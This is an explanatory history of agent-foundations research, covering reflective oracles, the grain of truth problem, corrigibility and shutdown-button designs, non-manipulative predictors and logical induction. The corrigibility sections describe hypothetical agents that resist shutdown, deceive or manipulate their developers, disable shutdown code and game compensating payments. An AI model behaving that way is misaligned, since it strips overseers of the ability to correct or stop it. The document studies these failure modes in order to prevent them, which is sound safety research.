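Fallenstein's first, logic-based version assigned a number between 0 and 1 to each suitable pair of sentences that could not both be true. The number was 0 if the first sentence was true, 1 if the second was, and could be any value if neither was. To choose between two actions, an agent used the sentences "the first action is strictly better" and "the second action is strictly better". If the actions were equally good, neither sentence was true and the agent's choice could be random. This version already contained the main idea, but its proof assumed an infinite set so large that standard set theory does not guarantee it exists.

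Christiano's version with programs needed no such assumption. For a program that randomly outputs 1 or 0 but may never finish, he proposed an oracle that returns a number close to the range from P(output is 1) to 1 − P(output is 0). If the program always finishes, the range is a single point. If it outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise never finishes, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7, and the oracle can split the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs in any way.

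Fallenstein simplified this to yes-or-no questions about a threshold but dropped the range, so the predictor in the third post needed precautions against programs that never finish. It tested each randomly chosen program and printed an endless string of zeros if the program failed. If the program passed, the predictor printed a 1 and then ran a version that could not get stuck. One could then recover the intended predictions by considering only outputs that started with a 1. Fallenstein thought there was probably a more elegant way.

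The more elegant method came out of a further exchange with Christiano. In *Multibit reflective oracles* (Fallenstein, 2015), the oracle treats every program as if it printed an endless stream of bits. When a program stops printing, the oracle fills in the rest using some arbitrary but consistent distribution. To define a universal predictor, one picks a program at random, favouring short ones, runs it, and asks the oracle about the result. This in effect restored the freedom that Christiano's range had allowed from the start.

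In Fallenstein's *single bit reflective oracles are enough*, the post that did away with streams, a hypothesis is a program that reads the bits so far and outputs the next one. Multiplication then gives the probability of a longer string. For the string 011, for instance, it is

P(0) × P(1 after 0) × P(1 after 01).

For AIXI, the program also reads the agent's past actions. Fallenstein and colleagues found the method while working out how to extend reflective Solomonoff induction to a reflective AIXI, which *Welcome!* had listed among the topics Fallenstein planned to post about within two weeks.

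*Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) presented the finished form of reflective AIXI. It defined versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI that can reason about environments containing equally powerful reasoners. The reflective AIXI agent considers every environment that a program with the oracle can produce. It also uses the oracle to choose its actions, so a copy of the agent can appear inside one of those environments.

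The forum's readers had therefore seen the definition, the existence proof and the construction of the universal predictor before the papers came out. The full proof of the theorem on Nash equilibria probably first appeared in the paper. Fallenstein had promised the theorem several times in posts and proved a stronger form of the existence theorem in preparation, but none of the posts in Taylor's digest is about the Nash theorem. The digest also lists a post by Nisan Stiennon on a thought experiment of Christiano's, in which a person asks themselves questions and immediately gets answers, each of which can draw on further questions.

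### The grain of truth problem

The 2015 papers left open whether such agents learn to predict one another if they start out without knowing each other's strategies. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in an endlessly repeated game eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each chooses the best response to its beliefs and gives some positive probability, called a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do.

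It is hard to find a set of strategies such that, when players consider every strategy in the set possible, their best responses also belong to it. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma and consider only strategies of this kind: cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about the other's t, its best response is another strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. If they also consider "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, the best response may be outside the set, so each player may use a strategy that the other considered impossible. Several mathematicians proved that sets with various desirable properties could not exist, and the sets known to work were small.

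Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used the set of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out. It contains every computable strategy, and it also contains the players' best responses to it:

1. If programs with the oracle produce the game and the other players' moves, then another program with the oracle can produce everything that one player experiences.
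2. By repeatedly asking whether a probability is above or below some threshold, the player can narrow down what each action is worth. Each question halves the range, so ten questions pin a probability down to within about a thousandth.
3. No amount of narrowing down can show that two actions are exactly equal, but the oracle can compare them directly and randomise if they are.
4. So a program with the oracle can carry out the best response, which puts it in the set.

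Even with a grain of truth, agents may play badly if they must also learn the rules of the game. For example, an agent that believes a door probably leads to permanent disaster may never open it, and so never discover that the largest rewards are behind it. Leike and colleagues addressed this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. Agents that do this explore enough to learn, and converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategy.

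This went well beyond what contributors had posted on the forum, but it did not quite solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), who included two of the 2016 paper's three authors, acknowledged that the earlier paper had not correctly stated and proved a full solution. Kalai and Lehrer's players know the game and act on their whole range of beliefs, while the 2016 paper had focused on unknown games and Thompson sampling. Wyeth and colleagues proved that players like Kalai and Lehrer's also converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, even in games like Matching Pennies, where an equilibrium requires random play but nothing obliges such players to randomise.

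Wyeth and colleagues also had to tighten the definition of the oracle. For the program that never finishes two times in ten, the 2016 definition allowed the oracle to randomise its answer in any way at every threshold between 0.5 and 0.7. They returned to a stricter rule, under which the oracle must pick one value in that range and answer yes to all thresholds below it and no to all thresholds above it. This made it possible to extend the theory from programs that output 0 or 1 to programs with any finite set of outputs.

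### Learning part of a pattern

Kusum's paper, written in August 2026 for a research fellowship with Wyeth as one of the mentors, applies the oracle to prediction alone. Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while no program could produce the odd-numbered bits. A good predictor should learn the rule for the even bits. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn it, although adjusting its probabilities to add up to 1 fixes this case.

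With a reflective oracle, a short proof shows that the predictor succeeds. The proof compares it with a rival that copies the predictor's forecasts for the odd bits and applies the rule to the even ones. Any program with the oracle can access the predictor's forecasts, so the rival is one of the hypotheses the predictor already considers. The predictor's total loss can therefore exceed the rival's by at most a fixed amount that depends on the length of the rival's description. The loss on a bit is the logarithm of one over the probability the predictor gave it, so a bit given a probability of ½ adds one unit of loss.

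The two make identical forecasts on the odd bits, so their losses differ only on the even bits, where the rival is always right and loses nothing. If the fixed amount is 20 units, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of ½ or less at most 20 times, however long the sequence runs. The ordinary predictor has no such rival among its hypotheses, because they cannot compute its forecasts. Kusum extends the argument to rules that give only upper and lower limits on a probability.

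### What an uncomputable oracle is good for

No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. After the 2015 papers, a reader wrote versions of reflective Solomonoff induction and AIXI in the programming language Haskell, but could report only that the code passed the language's consistency checks. In her digest, Taylor called the oracles a useful model but not a complete solution to how an agent should predict a world it is part of.

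Leike and colleagues answered part of this objection by constructing a reflective oracle that is "limit computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is. The program takes the first k questions and looks for answers, in steps of 1/2^k, that are consistent when every program in those questions runs for k steps. It then increases k by one and repeats the search, going back to change earlier answers if it can't continue from them.

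As a corollary, a reflective oracle cannot solve the halting problem. If it could, a program could calculate the limit-computable oracle's answer to a question about itself, without asking the oracle that question, and always do the opposite. The paradox would then return, because there would be no randomness left to prevent it.

Limit computability means that programs can approach what the theory describes, which AIXI's critics had reason to doubt, but it does not provide a practical method. Three questions have 9³ = 729 possible tables of answers, and ten have 1,025¹⁰, or about 10³⁰. Finding the answers through Nash equilibria avoids listing the tables, but this works only for finite sets of questions, and nobody knows a fast way to find equilibria in large games.

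### Who chooses the oracle

Another limitation is that the theory does not determine which oracle the agents use. Suppose two drivers approach each other and each wants to keep to the same side as the other. Each asks the oracle whether the other is more likely than not to keep left. The rules allow an oracle under which both always keep left, another under which both always keep right, and a third under which each tosses a coin. Slepnev asked whether bargaining problems were therefore "outsourced" to the oracle, and Fallenstein agreed that the oracle settles the choice of equilibrium.

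Because all the agents consult the same oracle, they also start with a kind of agreement that real agents would have to reach. For example, two drivers who had never met could not assume that they shared an oracle that outputs "left".

The choice of oracle often makes no difference. Wyeth and colleagues proved that all reflective oracles give the same probabilities for a process if an ordinary program can calculate those probabilities to any desired accuracy. But the oracles can differ where agents' predictions depend on one another, and Fallenstein introduced them for those cases. Classical game theory has the same gap, since it often allows several equilibria and does not predict which one people will play. Reflective oracles explain why agents would play an equilibrium, but not which one.

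### Cooperation between similar agents

Slepnev also asked whether Fallenstein's agents would defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Fallenstein replied that they would, but did not mean this as a recommendation. They do worse in this game than the programs that use Löb's theorem to cooperate. The agents defect because of their decision theory, not the oracle. *Reflective Oracles* uses causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes and treats the other player's choice as fixed. On the forum, Taylor tried to combine the oracle with updateless decision theory, but was dissatisfied because an agent would act as if its decision determined only what its exact copies did.

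Ten years later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) took a different approach, using agents that predict their own actions along with everything else in the world. The agents were developed mostly at Google. Each one considers programs for whole universes that contain it. A universe with two similar agents usually has a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents, because the program can use the same code twice. The agent therefore gives extra weight to the hypothesis that others resemble it, and treats its own choice as evidence of what they will choose.

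Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that assigns probability q to the other making the same choice expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. Cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%, and an agent facing its own copy can easily be that confident.

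For this to work, each agent's hypotheses have to include a universe that contains the other agents, which is the grain of truth problem again. Meulemans and colleagues solved it with reflective oracles, and one of them later named Leike's earlier oracle work as an inspiration. They had done most of their work before Wyeth's paper appeared and had not known about it. They proved that their agents converge to a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent does approximately the best it can given its beliefs, including those about how its choices are correlated with other agents' choices.

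Those beliefs may be wrong, so Soares's argument that conditioning on an action is not enough applies to these agents. An agent that expects to cooperate only if it malfunctions may wrongly conclude that cooperating has bad results. It then never cooperates, so it never discovers the mistake.

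## Corrigibility and utility indifference

An agent that can predict every other agent may still have the wrong goal, and its developers will then want to correct it or switch it off. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong wrote a paper on how to build an agent that would allow this. MIRI announced it in *New paper* (2014) on 18 October, about two weeks before Fallenstein opened the forum. Much of the forum's early work on control aimed to repair Armstrong's utility indifference, a method the paper had examined.

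### Why an agent protects its goal

Suppose developers build an agent to make as much money as possible, then realise that this was a mistake. The agent would make less money with a different goal, so it has reason to stop them from changing its goal. It may understand that they meant something else, but its goal is still to make money. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) pointed out that such an agent also has reason to deceive its developers, perhaps until it is powerful enough to resist them openly.

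"Corrigibility" questions whether penalties for deception would help. A penalised agent still gains by misleading its developers, so it has reason to look for ways to do so that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Leaving the agent uncertain about its goal doesn't solve the problem either. An agent told to learn what satisfies people and then maximise it might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

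To make the problem small enough for mathematics, they considered an agent with a shutdown button and set five requirements:

- The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
- It has no reason to prevent a press.
- It has no reason to cause a press.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

### The compensating payment

Suppose an agent expects a score of 10 if nobody presses the button and 2 if somebody does. If the chance of a press is 50%, it expects 6 on average. Cutting that chance to 10% would raise the average to 9.2, so the agent would give up as much as 3.2 points to disable the button or mislead its developers.

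Adding 8 to the agent's score whenever somebody presses the button makes it expect 10 either way, so it has no reason to press the button or to block it. The bonus doesn't affect what the agent does after a press, because it gets the same 8 whatever it does then. But the bonus has to be the right size. If it were 5, the agent would still gain by blocking the button. If it were 12, the agent would expect 14 from a press, and if it couldn't reach the button, it would have reason to do something alarming so that the developers press it. Soares and colleagues proved that the first problem arises whenever the score for shutting down is low enough relative to the score for continuing, and the second whenever it is high enough.

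A fixed payment also goes out of date. If a setback cuts the agent's prospects from 10 to 6, a payment of 8 still makes a press worth 10, and the agent has reason to press the button. So the payment has to follow the agent's expectations:

payment = (expected score without a press) − (expected score with a press).

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) had proposed this kind of compensation for an AI guarded by someone with a detonator, who was ready to blow it up if it turned against people. A clever AI would first seize the detonator or manipulate the guard, but it would have no reason to if it valued being blown up as much as succeeding. Its plans would then be simpler and easier to stop. The developers would need to be able to modify the AI's utility function (the rule that scores outcomes), but they wouldn't need to understand its goal.

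Armstrong attached the payment to a random event X on which the detonation depended, such as a quantum measurement. Let U(E₁) and U(E₀) be the agent's expected utilities if X happens and if it doesn't, given the same history up to that point. In every world ω where X happens, the original utility u(ω) becomes

v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

The average of v over the worlds where X happens is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀), which is also its average over the worlds where X doesn't happen. Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement because the agent can't change the probabilities of the results. The agent also can't discover in advance that one result is impossible. Such a discovery could make it divide zero by zero when it calculated the compensating term.

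One alternative was to make the agent believe that X would never happen. Armstrong thought, in the early LessWrong post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, that this would have the same effect but was unwise, because a very intelligent agent might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs and change them back. Fallenstein and colleagues later found that the compensating utility could itself make an agent act on a false belief.

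### Infinite improbability drives

Soares and colleagues used a version in which the payment depends directly on the button. Let p be the probability of a press, n the agent's expected score if nobody presses, and s its expected score if somebody does. Its overall expectation is

(1 − p) × n + p × (s + n − s) = n.

The probability p drops out, as intended. But n is an average over only the worlds where nobody presses the button, and the agent can influence which worlds those are.

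Suppose the agent has $10 and can spend $1 on a lottery ticket that has a one in 10,000 chance of paying $1,000. The ticket is worth ten cents on average, so a sensible agent wouldn't buy it. This agent buys it and builds a robot arm that presses the button unless the ticket wins. The button now stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so n is $1,009. If the ticket loses, the arm presses the button and the payment brings the agent's score up to 1,009, so the agent acts as if it were certain to win.

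Yudkowsky called this an "infinite improbability drive", after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that works by making wildly improbable things happen. The same trick is more worrying when the agent stands to lose something, because it would "prevent" a setback by arranging for the button to be pressed whenever the setback occurred.

The physicist Max Tegmark asked Fallenstein whether every way of combining a normal goal with a shutdown goal would have this fault. Fallenstein answered that the question wasn't quite well-formed, because the paper's formal requirement already determines what the agent does in every situation, so any other utility function that meets it must produce the same behaviour. Someone could propose a different requirement, but mathematics alone can't settle whether it captures what people want.

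Armstrong pointed out that his own proposal differed because it relied on a random event as well as the button. Fallenstein modelled this in the post "Utility indifference and infinite improbability drives". In the model, pressing the button sends a signal down a wire, which has a tiny chance, say one in 10¹⁰⁰, of failing to carry it. The agent switches goals only if the signal gets through. The compensating utility makes the agent value a press whose signal gets through as much as one whose signal doesn't.

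Fallenstein could see no way for the agent to build an improbability drive if it can't influence the wire, but had no proof. But once somebody has pressed the button, the agent acts as if it were sure the wire had failed. So it can offer to press its own button and give a businessman everything it owns if the signal gets through, provided he gives it ten times as much if the wire fails. He accepts, and the agent almost certainly loses everything. Fallenstein tried changing the formula so that it never depended on an event with zero probability, but the agent would still make the deal.

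The computer scientist Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor tried requiring the agent's assumed chance of a button press to match the real one. Yudkowsky's later article, also called *Utility indifference*, explains this approach with an asteroid that has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. Suppose an agent weighs its normal and shutdown goals as if the chance of a press were fixed at 10%. It can then plan to press the button if the asteroid hits, which makes the chance of a hit look like 10%. The real chance of a press under this plan is 99%, and if the agent has to assume 99%, it does better by pressing only if the asteroid misses. But then the real chance of a press is 1%, and the agent does better by going back to its first plan, so it has no stable choice.

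Their full proposal therefore cut the link between the button and whatever caused a press, so that the agent would gain nothing by tying a press to the asteroid. Yudkowsky suspected that such an agent might misbehave because, when a press really did depend on something else, it would treat the actual world as nearly impossible.

### No reason to look after the button

Even without improbability drives, an indifferent agent has no reason to keep its button working. If the earlier agent, which expects 10 without a press and 2 with one, could save a little effort by deleting the code that shuts it down safely, it would do so. It would then carry on after a press, an outcome worth −50 under its shutdown goal, but the payment would rise from 8 to 60 and its score after a press would still be 10. Likewise, an agent that builds a successor has no reason to give it a button.

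Laurent Orseau and Armstrong found in 2016 that some simpler learning systems don't learn to avoid interruptions. Q-learning, for example, rates each situation by the best action available next. Interrupting the system and making it do nothing doesn't change that rating, so the system doesn't learn to avoid the situation. Another method, SARSA, uses the rewards the system actually gets, so it can learn to avoid interruptions unless its designers adjust it. Yudkowsky objected that these systems are safe only because they can't represent the possibility of interruption, and that a more capable agent would understand what the button that interrupts it does.

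### Predictors that don't manipulate people

Building a machine that only makes predictions may not avoid the problem. Fallenstein noted in the digest that a machine whose only goal is to predict correctly may still have reason to make the world easier to predict.

Suppose a manager asks a predictor how two products would sell. One has an even chance of success, and the other has a 99% chance of failing. Under the logarithmic loss from Kusum's work on reflective oracles, an honest forecast has an expected loss of 1 unit for the first product and about 0.08 for the second. The predictor can therefore reduce its expected loss by persuading the manager to launch the second, which will almost certainly fail.

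Fallenstein's "Predictors that don't try to manipulate you(?)" suggested a way to define an agent that tries to predict correctly but doesn't try to make its surroundings more predictable. Armstrong's "Non-manipulative oracles" had the machine predict what would happen if it gave no answer. To make this precise, he proposed giving it a small chance of staying silent, decided by a chaotic event it couldn't influence, and having it predict what happens in that case. Nobody reads an answer when the machine is silent, so it gains nothing by wording its answer to influence people.

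The drawback is that the machine predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. That is fine for an engineer who asks whether a bridge will collapse if nobody repairs it, but less useful to an investor who asks what a share will be worth after thousands of people have read the forecast. For the machine to learn from its mistakes, someone also has to check its predictions against what happens in the rare cases when they are withheld.

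Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* later proposed making predictors compete. If each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's, choosing the more predictable product helps both equally, so neither gains from it. A predictor can then score higher than its rival only by predicting better. This seems to depend on the rivals knowing much the same things, since a predictor that knew more about one product would still gain if the manager chose it.

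### Armstrong's other proposals

Armstrong's forum posts tried many variations on the same idea. In one, pressing the button allowed the agent to change its goal, rather than changing it directly, and a small bonus gave the agent a reason to do so. This dealt with the agent's reluctance to change, but the bonus also gave it a reason to get its operators to press the button. Armstrong argued that it would do this only if manipulating them was extremely easy, but it may well be for an agent much cleverer than its operators.

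An agent that learns its goals can also gain by influencing what it will learn. Suppose a household robot will ask its owner whether to clean the kitchen or sort the attic, and it expects to score 10 for the kitchen and 4 for the attic. It has reason to steer the owner towards the kitchen. Adding 6 to its score if the owner answers "attic" removes that reason. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) showed that the problem can be fully solved for agents that assign probabilities to possible goals, but warned that this might be too restrictive for agents in general.

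In two posts on "false thermodynamic miracles", he made use of the fault that Fallenstein had found. If a change to an agent's utilities can make it act on a false belief, developers might choose which belief. For example, an agent would have no reason to make a message manipulative if it acted as though a freak accident would destroy the message before anyone read it. He also suggested using the "evil" problems from the forum's work on decision theory. Every decision theory fails on at least one of these problems, so developers might be able to keep even a much cleverer agent uncertain about something they knew.

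Other posts proposed ways to limit how much an agent did. One described an agent that would do well on one goal while having little effect on many others. In another, an agent builds a second agent, knowing that random noise will alter the second agent's goal before it runs. This gives the first agent a reason to choose a design that still works after the change, and Armstrong hoped this would rule out extreme behaviour.

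Armstrong also described an agent that would learn the next day whether it had to maximise a goal or minimise it, with an even chance of each. Until then it would gather resources, which are useful either way. He hoped to "subtract" this agent from a normal one and leave an agent with no interest in resources for their own sake. When he read the digest, he commented that the subtraction no longer seemed a good idea.

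Two more posts dealt with other possible flaws in an agent's reasoning. One used a form of indifference to discourage acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate cooperate by predicting each other. The other concerned Pascal's Mugging, where a stranger promises an absurdly large reward and the agent gives in because even a tiny chance of getting it outweighs everything else. Armstrong's agent would cap the best and worst results at levels it had only a small chance of exceeding. The stranger's promise would then have little effect on the agent's decision, but so would a real catastrophe if it was unlikely enough. The digest called the method "unprincipled".

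### Bob, Alice and the radio

Yudkowsky and Soares still described the switch between goals as unsolved in material for their 2025 book. They wrote that they had presented the problem to workshops of mathematicians, including a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and nobody had a really good idea. A reader on LessWrong thought of a solution in a few minutes, then found it was very similar to utility indifference with a known fix.

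In the reader's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will get £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a radio button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If she presses it when he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10 for the delay, so he has no reason to press the button himself or to stop Alice from pressing it.

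The repair is that the payment depends on Bob's position at the moment of the press. This also deals with the lottery. An agent that has lost has only $9 left, so after a press the payment brings its score to 9 instead of 1,009. Its expected score with the ticket and the robot arm is therefore

(1/10,000) × 1,009 + (9,999/10,000) × 9 = 9.1,

which is less than the 10 it already has. It doesn't buy the ticket.

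The reader concluded that this fully solved the narrow problem of changing an agent's goal at any moment without giving it a reason to control the button. That seems right if people can write down the agent's utility function and calculate the payment. But the reader also noticed that Bob won't prepare for a press. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Alice will press the button, and a slightly different route would take Bob one minute longer if he kept going to the bridge but save him ten if he had to go to the cathedral. Anyone who cared about arriving would take that route. Bob doesn't, because the payment covers any delay. For the same reason, he wouldn't replace the battery in his radio.

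*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that some such drawback is unavoidable. No agent can coherently and reliably meet a weak condition of indifference to an event while also making sensible bets that don't change the event's probability, such as Bob's choice of route.

The argument that indifference misses the main problem starts from what Soares and colleagues wanted, which was an agent that would preferably help its developers correct it, repair a broken button or at least report it, and make sure its successors were correctable too. Bob merely doesn't interfere. That might be enough for a machine that only has to obey its first shutdown command, but not for one that rewrites its own code for years before anyone needs the button.

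In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman designed a safety layer to remove an advanced agent's incentive to resist changes to its goal, and proved that it works in a detailed model. A critic on the AI Alignment Forum objected that such proofs assume people can identify the event "somebody pressed the button" in the agent's own model of the world, which nobody knew how to do reliably. If the developers attach the utility adjustment to the wrong event, the agent still has an incentive to resist.

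### Agents that don't compare long lives with short ones

A different approach drops the requirement that an agent be able to rank every pair of outcomes. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues that the behaviour people want already implies that the agent can't rank every pair. They want it to spend nothing on causing or preventing a press of the shutdown button, but to spend resources on getting better results whether or not the button is pressed. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Thornley proved three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to control the button, even when they must give something up to do so. One of these conditions is that the agent can rank all its options.

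*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposed training agents to have preferences only between "trajectories" of the same length. A trajectory is, roughly, the agent's whole life until it is shut down. The agent would prefer a long life with more success to an equally long one with less, but would have no preference between a long life and a short one. By this, Thornley means that it would choose between them at random. With some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is.

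Suppose an agent that makes paperclips has a 50% chance of being shut down early. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, it will make 5 paperclips if shut down early and 10 otherwise. Blocking the button would cut the chance of early shutdown to 10%, but the agent would make one fewer paperclip in either case. An ordinary maximiser compares the expected totals, which are 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 for leaving the button alone and 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.5 for blocking it, so it blocks the button. Thornley's agent compares the totals in each case separately, 5 with 4 and 10 with 9, so it leaves the button alone even though its only goal is to make paperclips.

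Developers would train the agent by giving it less reward when it kept choosing lives of the same length, without letting it remember which lengths it had chosen before. Thornley and colleagues found that this worked for simple learning agents. Nobody has to calculate a payment or write down the agent's utility function, which is an advantage over indifference for systems whose goals come from training. However, simple agents are very different from systems that understand they are in training.

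The agent might still build other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley replies that it wouldn't give up anything to keep this secret, so people would probably notice and could intervene. He makes a similar point about improbability drives, in which an agent arranges for bad news to coincide with shutdown. The proposal is therefore a useful extra safeguard, as he intended, but it relies on people who are watching and able to act.

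In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) instead proposed AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. An AI with a dangerous capability would then tend to reveal it by using it to shut itself down. The proposal deliberately breaks the rule against agents that cause their own shutdown, and Goldstein and Robinson had to answer the 2015 objection that such an AI would manipulate people into pressing the button. The original requirements still guide other work. In a workshop paper, Nayebi (2026) restated all five as a safety target that doesn't require specifying all of human values first.

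## Probabilities for mathematical statements

The forum's proof-searching agents and reflective oracles depended on devices that no computer can run. A real agent has limited time, so it has to act on guesses about programs it can't run to the end and theorems it hasn't proved. Soares and Fallenstein devoted a section of MIRI's research agenda to this problem, called logical uncertainty. In 2016, several of the forum's contributors working on it developed logical induction, probably their best-known result.

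### The odds on a digit of pi

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. A buyer who hasn't worked out the digit should pay about 10 cents for it, because there are ten possible digits and no obvious reason to favour one. A computer could find the digit in a moment, and the ticket would then be worth either $1 or nothing.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow the 10-cent price. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, arithmetic alone proves it, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that a perfect reasoner must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the same rule makes the probability zero. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the difficulty by 1950.

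Uncertainty about mathematical statements differs from uncertainty about the physical world. Someone who knows what program a computer runs may be unsure of its output because the input came from a coin toss they didn't see, and they have to look at the coin to find out. They may also be unsure because they haven't worked out what the program does with its input, which they can resolve by thinking alone.

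In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested applying the rule only to implications that the reasoner has already proved. That permits the 10-cent price, but also a 90-cent price. It gives no guidance on what to believe before the reasoner finds a proof, which is when an agent most needs a probability.

### Earlier methods

Abram Demski published one way of assigning such probabilities in 2012, before the forum existed. His method builds a mathematical theory at random. It draws sentences one after another, with short ones more likely to come up, and keeps each sentence unless it contradicts those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. These probabilities obey every rule of logic, and a program can approach them by running for longer and longer.

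Good behaviour in the limit is a weak guarantee, however. Garrabrant and colleagues noted that a reasoner could meet it and still be certain both that a program will output 0 and that it will output 1, until the reasoner finishes running the program.

In 2015 Garrabrant posted a series on the forum, "Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty", about what a reasoner should believe about a mathematical statement before it can prove or disprove it. One test used numbers too large for anyone to compute their first digits. In many lists of large numbers, about 30.1% begin with a 1, a pattern known as Benford's law. A good reasoner's probability that such a number begins with a 1 should therefore settle at 30.1%. In 2016 Garrabrant, Demski and five others published an algorithm that passes the test.

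The same year, *Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares, dealt with relations between sentences. If a program keeps producing sets of sentences with exactly one true sentence in each, the probabilities in each set should come to add up to 1 even before proofs settle which sentence is true. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor studied forecasting with no limit on how long forecasters may wait to learn whether they were right. In April 2016 MIRI announced that it could now handle statistical patterns and logical relations separately, but had no method for handling both together.

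*Logical Induction* supplied one that September. It cites these papers and Demski's 2012 method, but none of the forum's posts, and it thanks Demski, Eisenstat, Kosoy, Christiano and several other contributors for comments and discussions. The posts show what the paper's authors had been working on, but there is no good evidence that any one post was the source of the main idea, which was to treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market.

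### A market in theorems

A standard argument for the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explained why avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a standard for mathematics. A bookmaker who has computed a digit of pi can take money from anyone who hasn't, so only a reasoner who knew all of mathematics would be safe. They therefore limited what the bookmaker can compute.

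Their market has three parts:

- **Prices.** Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, and has to buy or sell shares at that price. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%.
- **Theorems.** A slow process adds to a list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, the list might contain everything that PA can prove in at most n characters.
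- **Traders.** A trader is a program that sees the day's prices and all earlier ones, then places orders. An efficient trader must work out its strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

Most sentences remain unproved on any given day, so there is usually no single answer to how much a trader's shares are worth. Garrabrant and colleagues instead consider every "plausible world", meaning every way of labelling sentences true or false that agrees with the theorems so far under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken across all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is:

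No efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

A reasoner whose prices meet it is a logical inductor.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 20. By day 19 the trader has spent $9.50, all of which it loses in a plausible world where the sentence is false. From day 20 every share is certainly worth $1, so the trader is $10 ahead and gains another 50 cents every day. This market fails the criterion because the trader has risked only $9.50 and its winnings can grow without limit. The reasoner can limit this trader's profit by raising the price. If the gap below $1 halves each day, starting from 50 cents on day 20, the trader's purchases from then on earn at most $1 in total.

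Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of φ and ψ is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

A similar argument shows that prices have to settle. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy a share at 40, sell it at 60 and repeat, making 20 cents each time. The trader must never hold more than one share, because otherwise it could keep buying through a long period of low prices and risk an unlimited sum.

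Garrabrant and colleagues listed twelve requirements for reasoning about logic, many of them taken from earlier philosophers and mathematicians. They designed logical inductors to meet only two: a program can compute the probabilities, and no efficient trader can exploit them. The other ten follow from these two. This is the best argument for the criterion, since a definition that only captured something about gambling probably wouldn't imply so much about reasoning.

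### How the algorithm sets prices

*Logical Induction* also proves that a program can meet the criterion. Its algorithm sets up a contest between a market-maker and a firm that combines every efficient trader.

1. **List the traders.** The algorithm pairs every possible program with every possible time limit. A program that misses its limit places no orders that day.
2. **Give them budgets.** One copy of each trader gets a budget of $1, another gets $2, and so on. The algorithm scales down any order that could cost a copy more than its budget in some plausible world.
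3. **Combine them into a firm.** Trader number k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 1/2^(k+b). With these weights, the firm can lose at most $2 in total.
4. **Choose the prices.** On day n the market-maker looks for prices at which the firm gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. Its gains over all days therefore stay below ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1.

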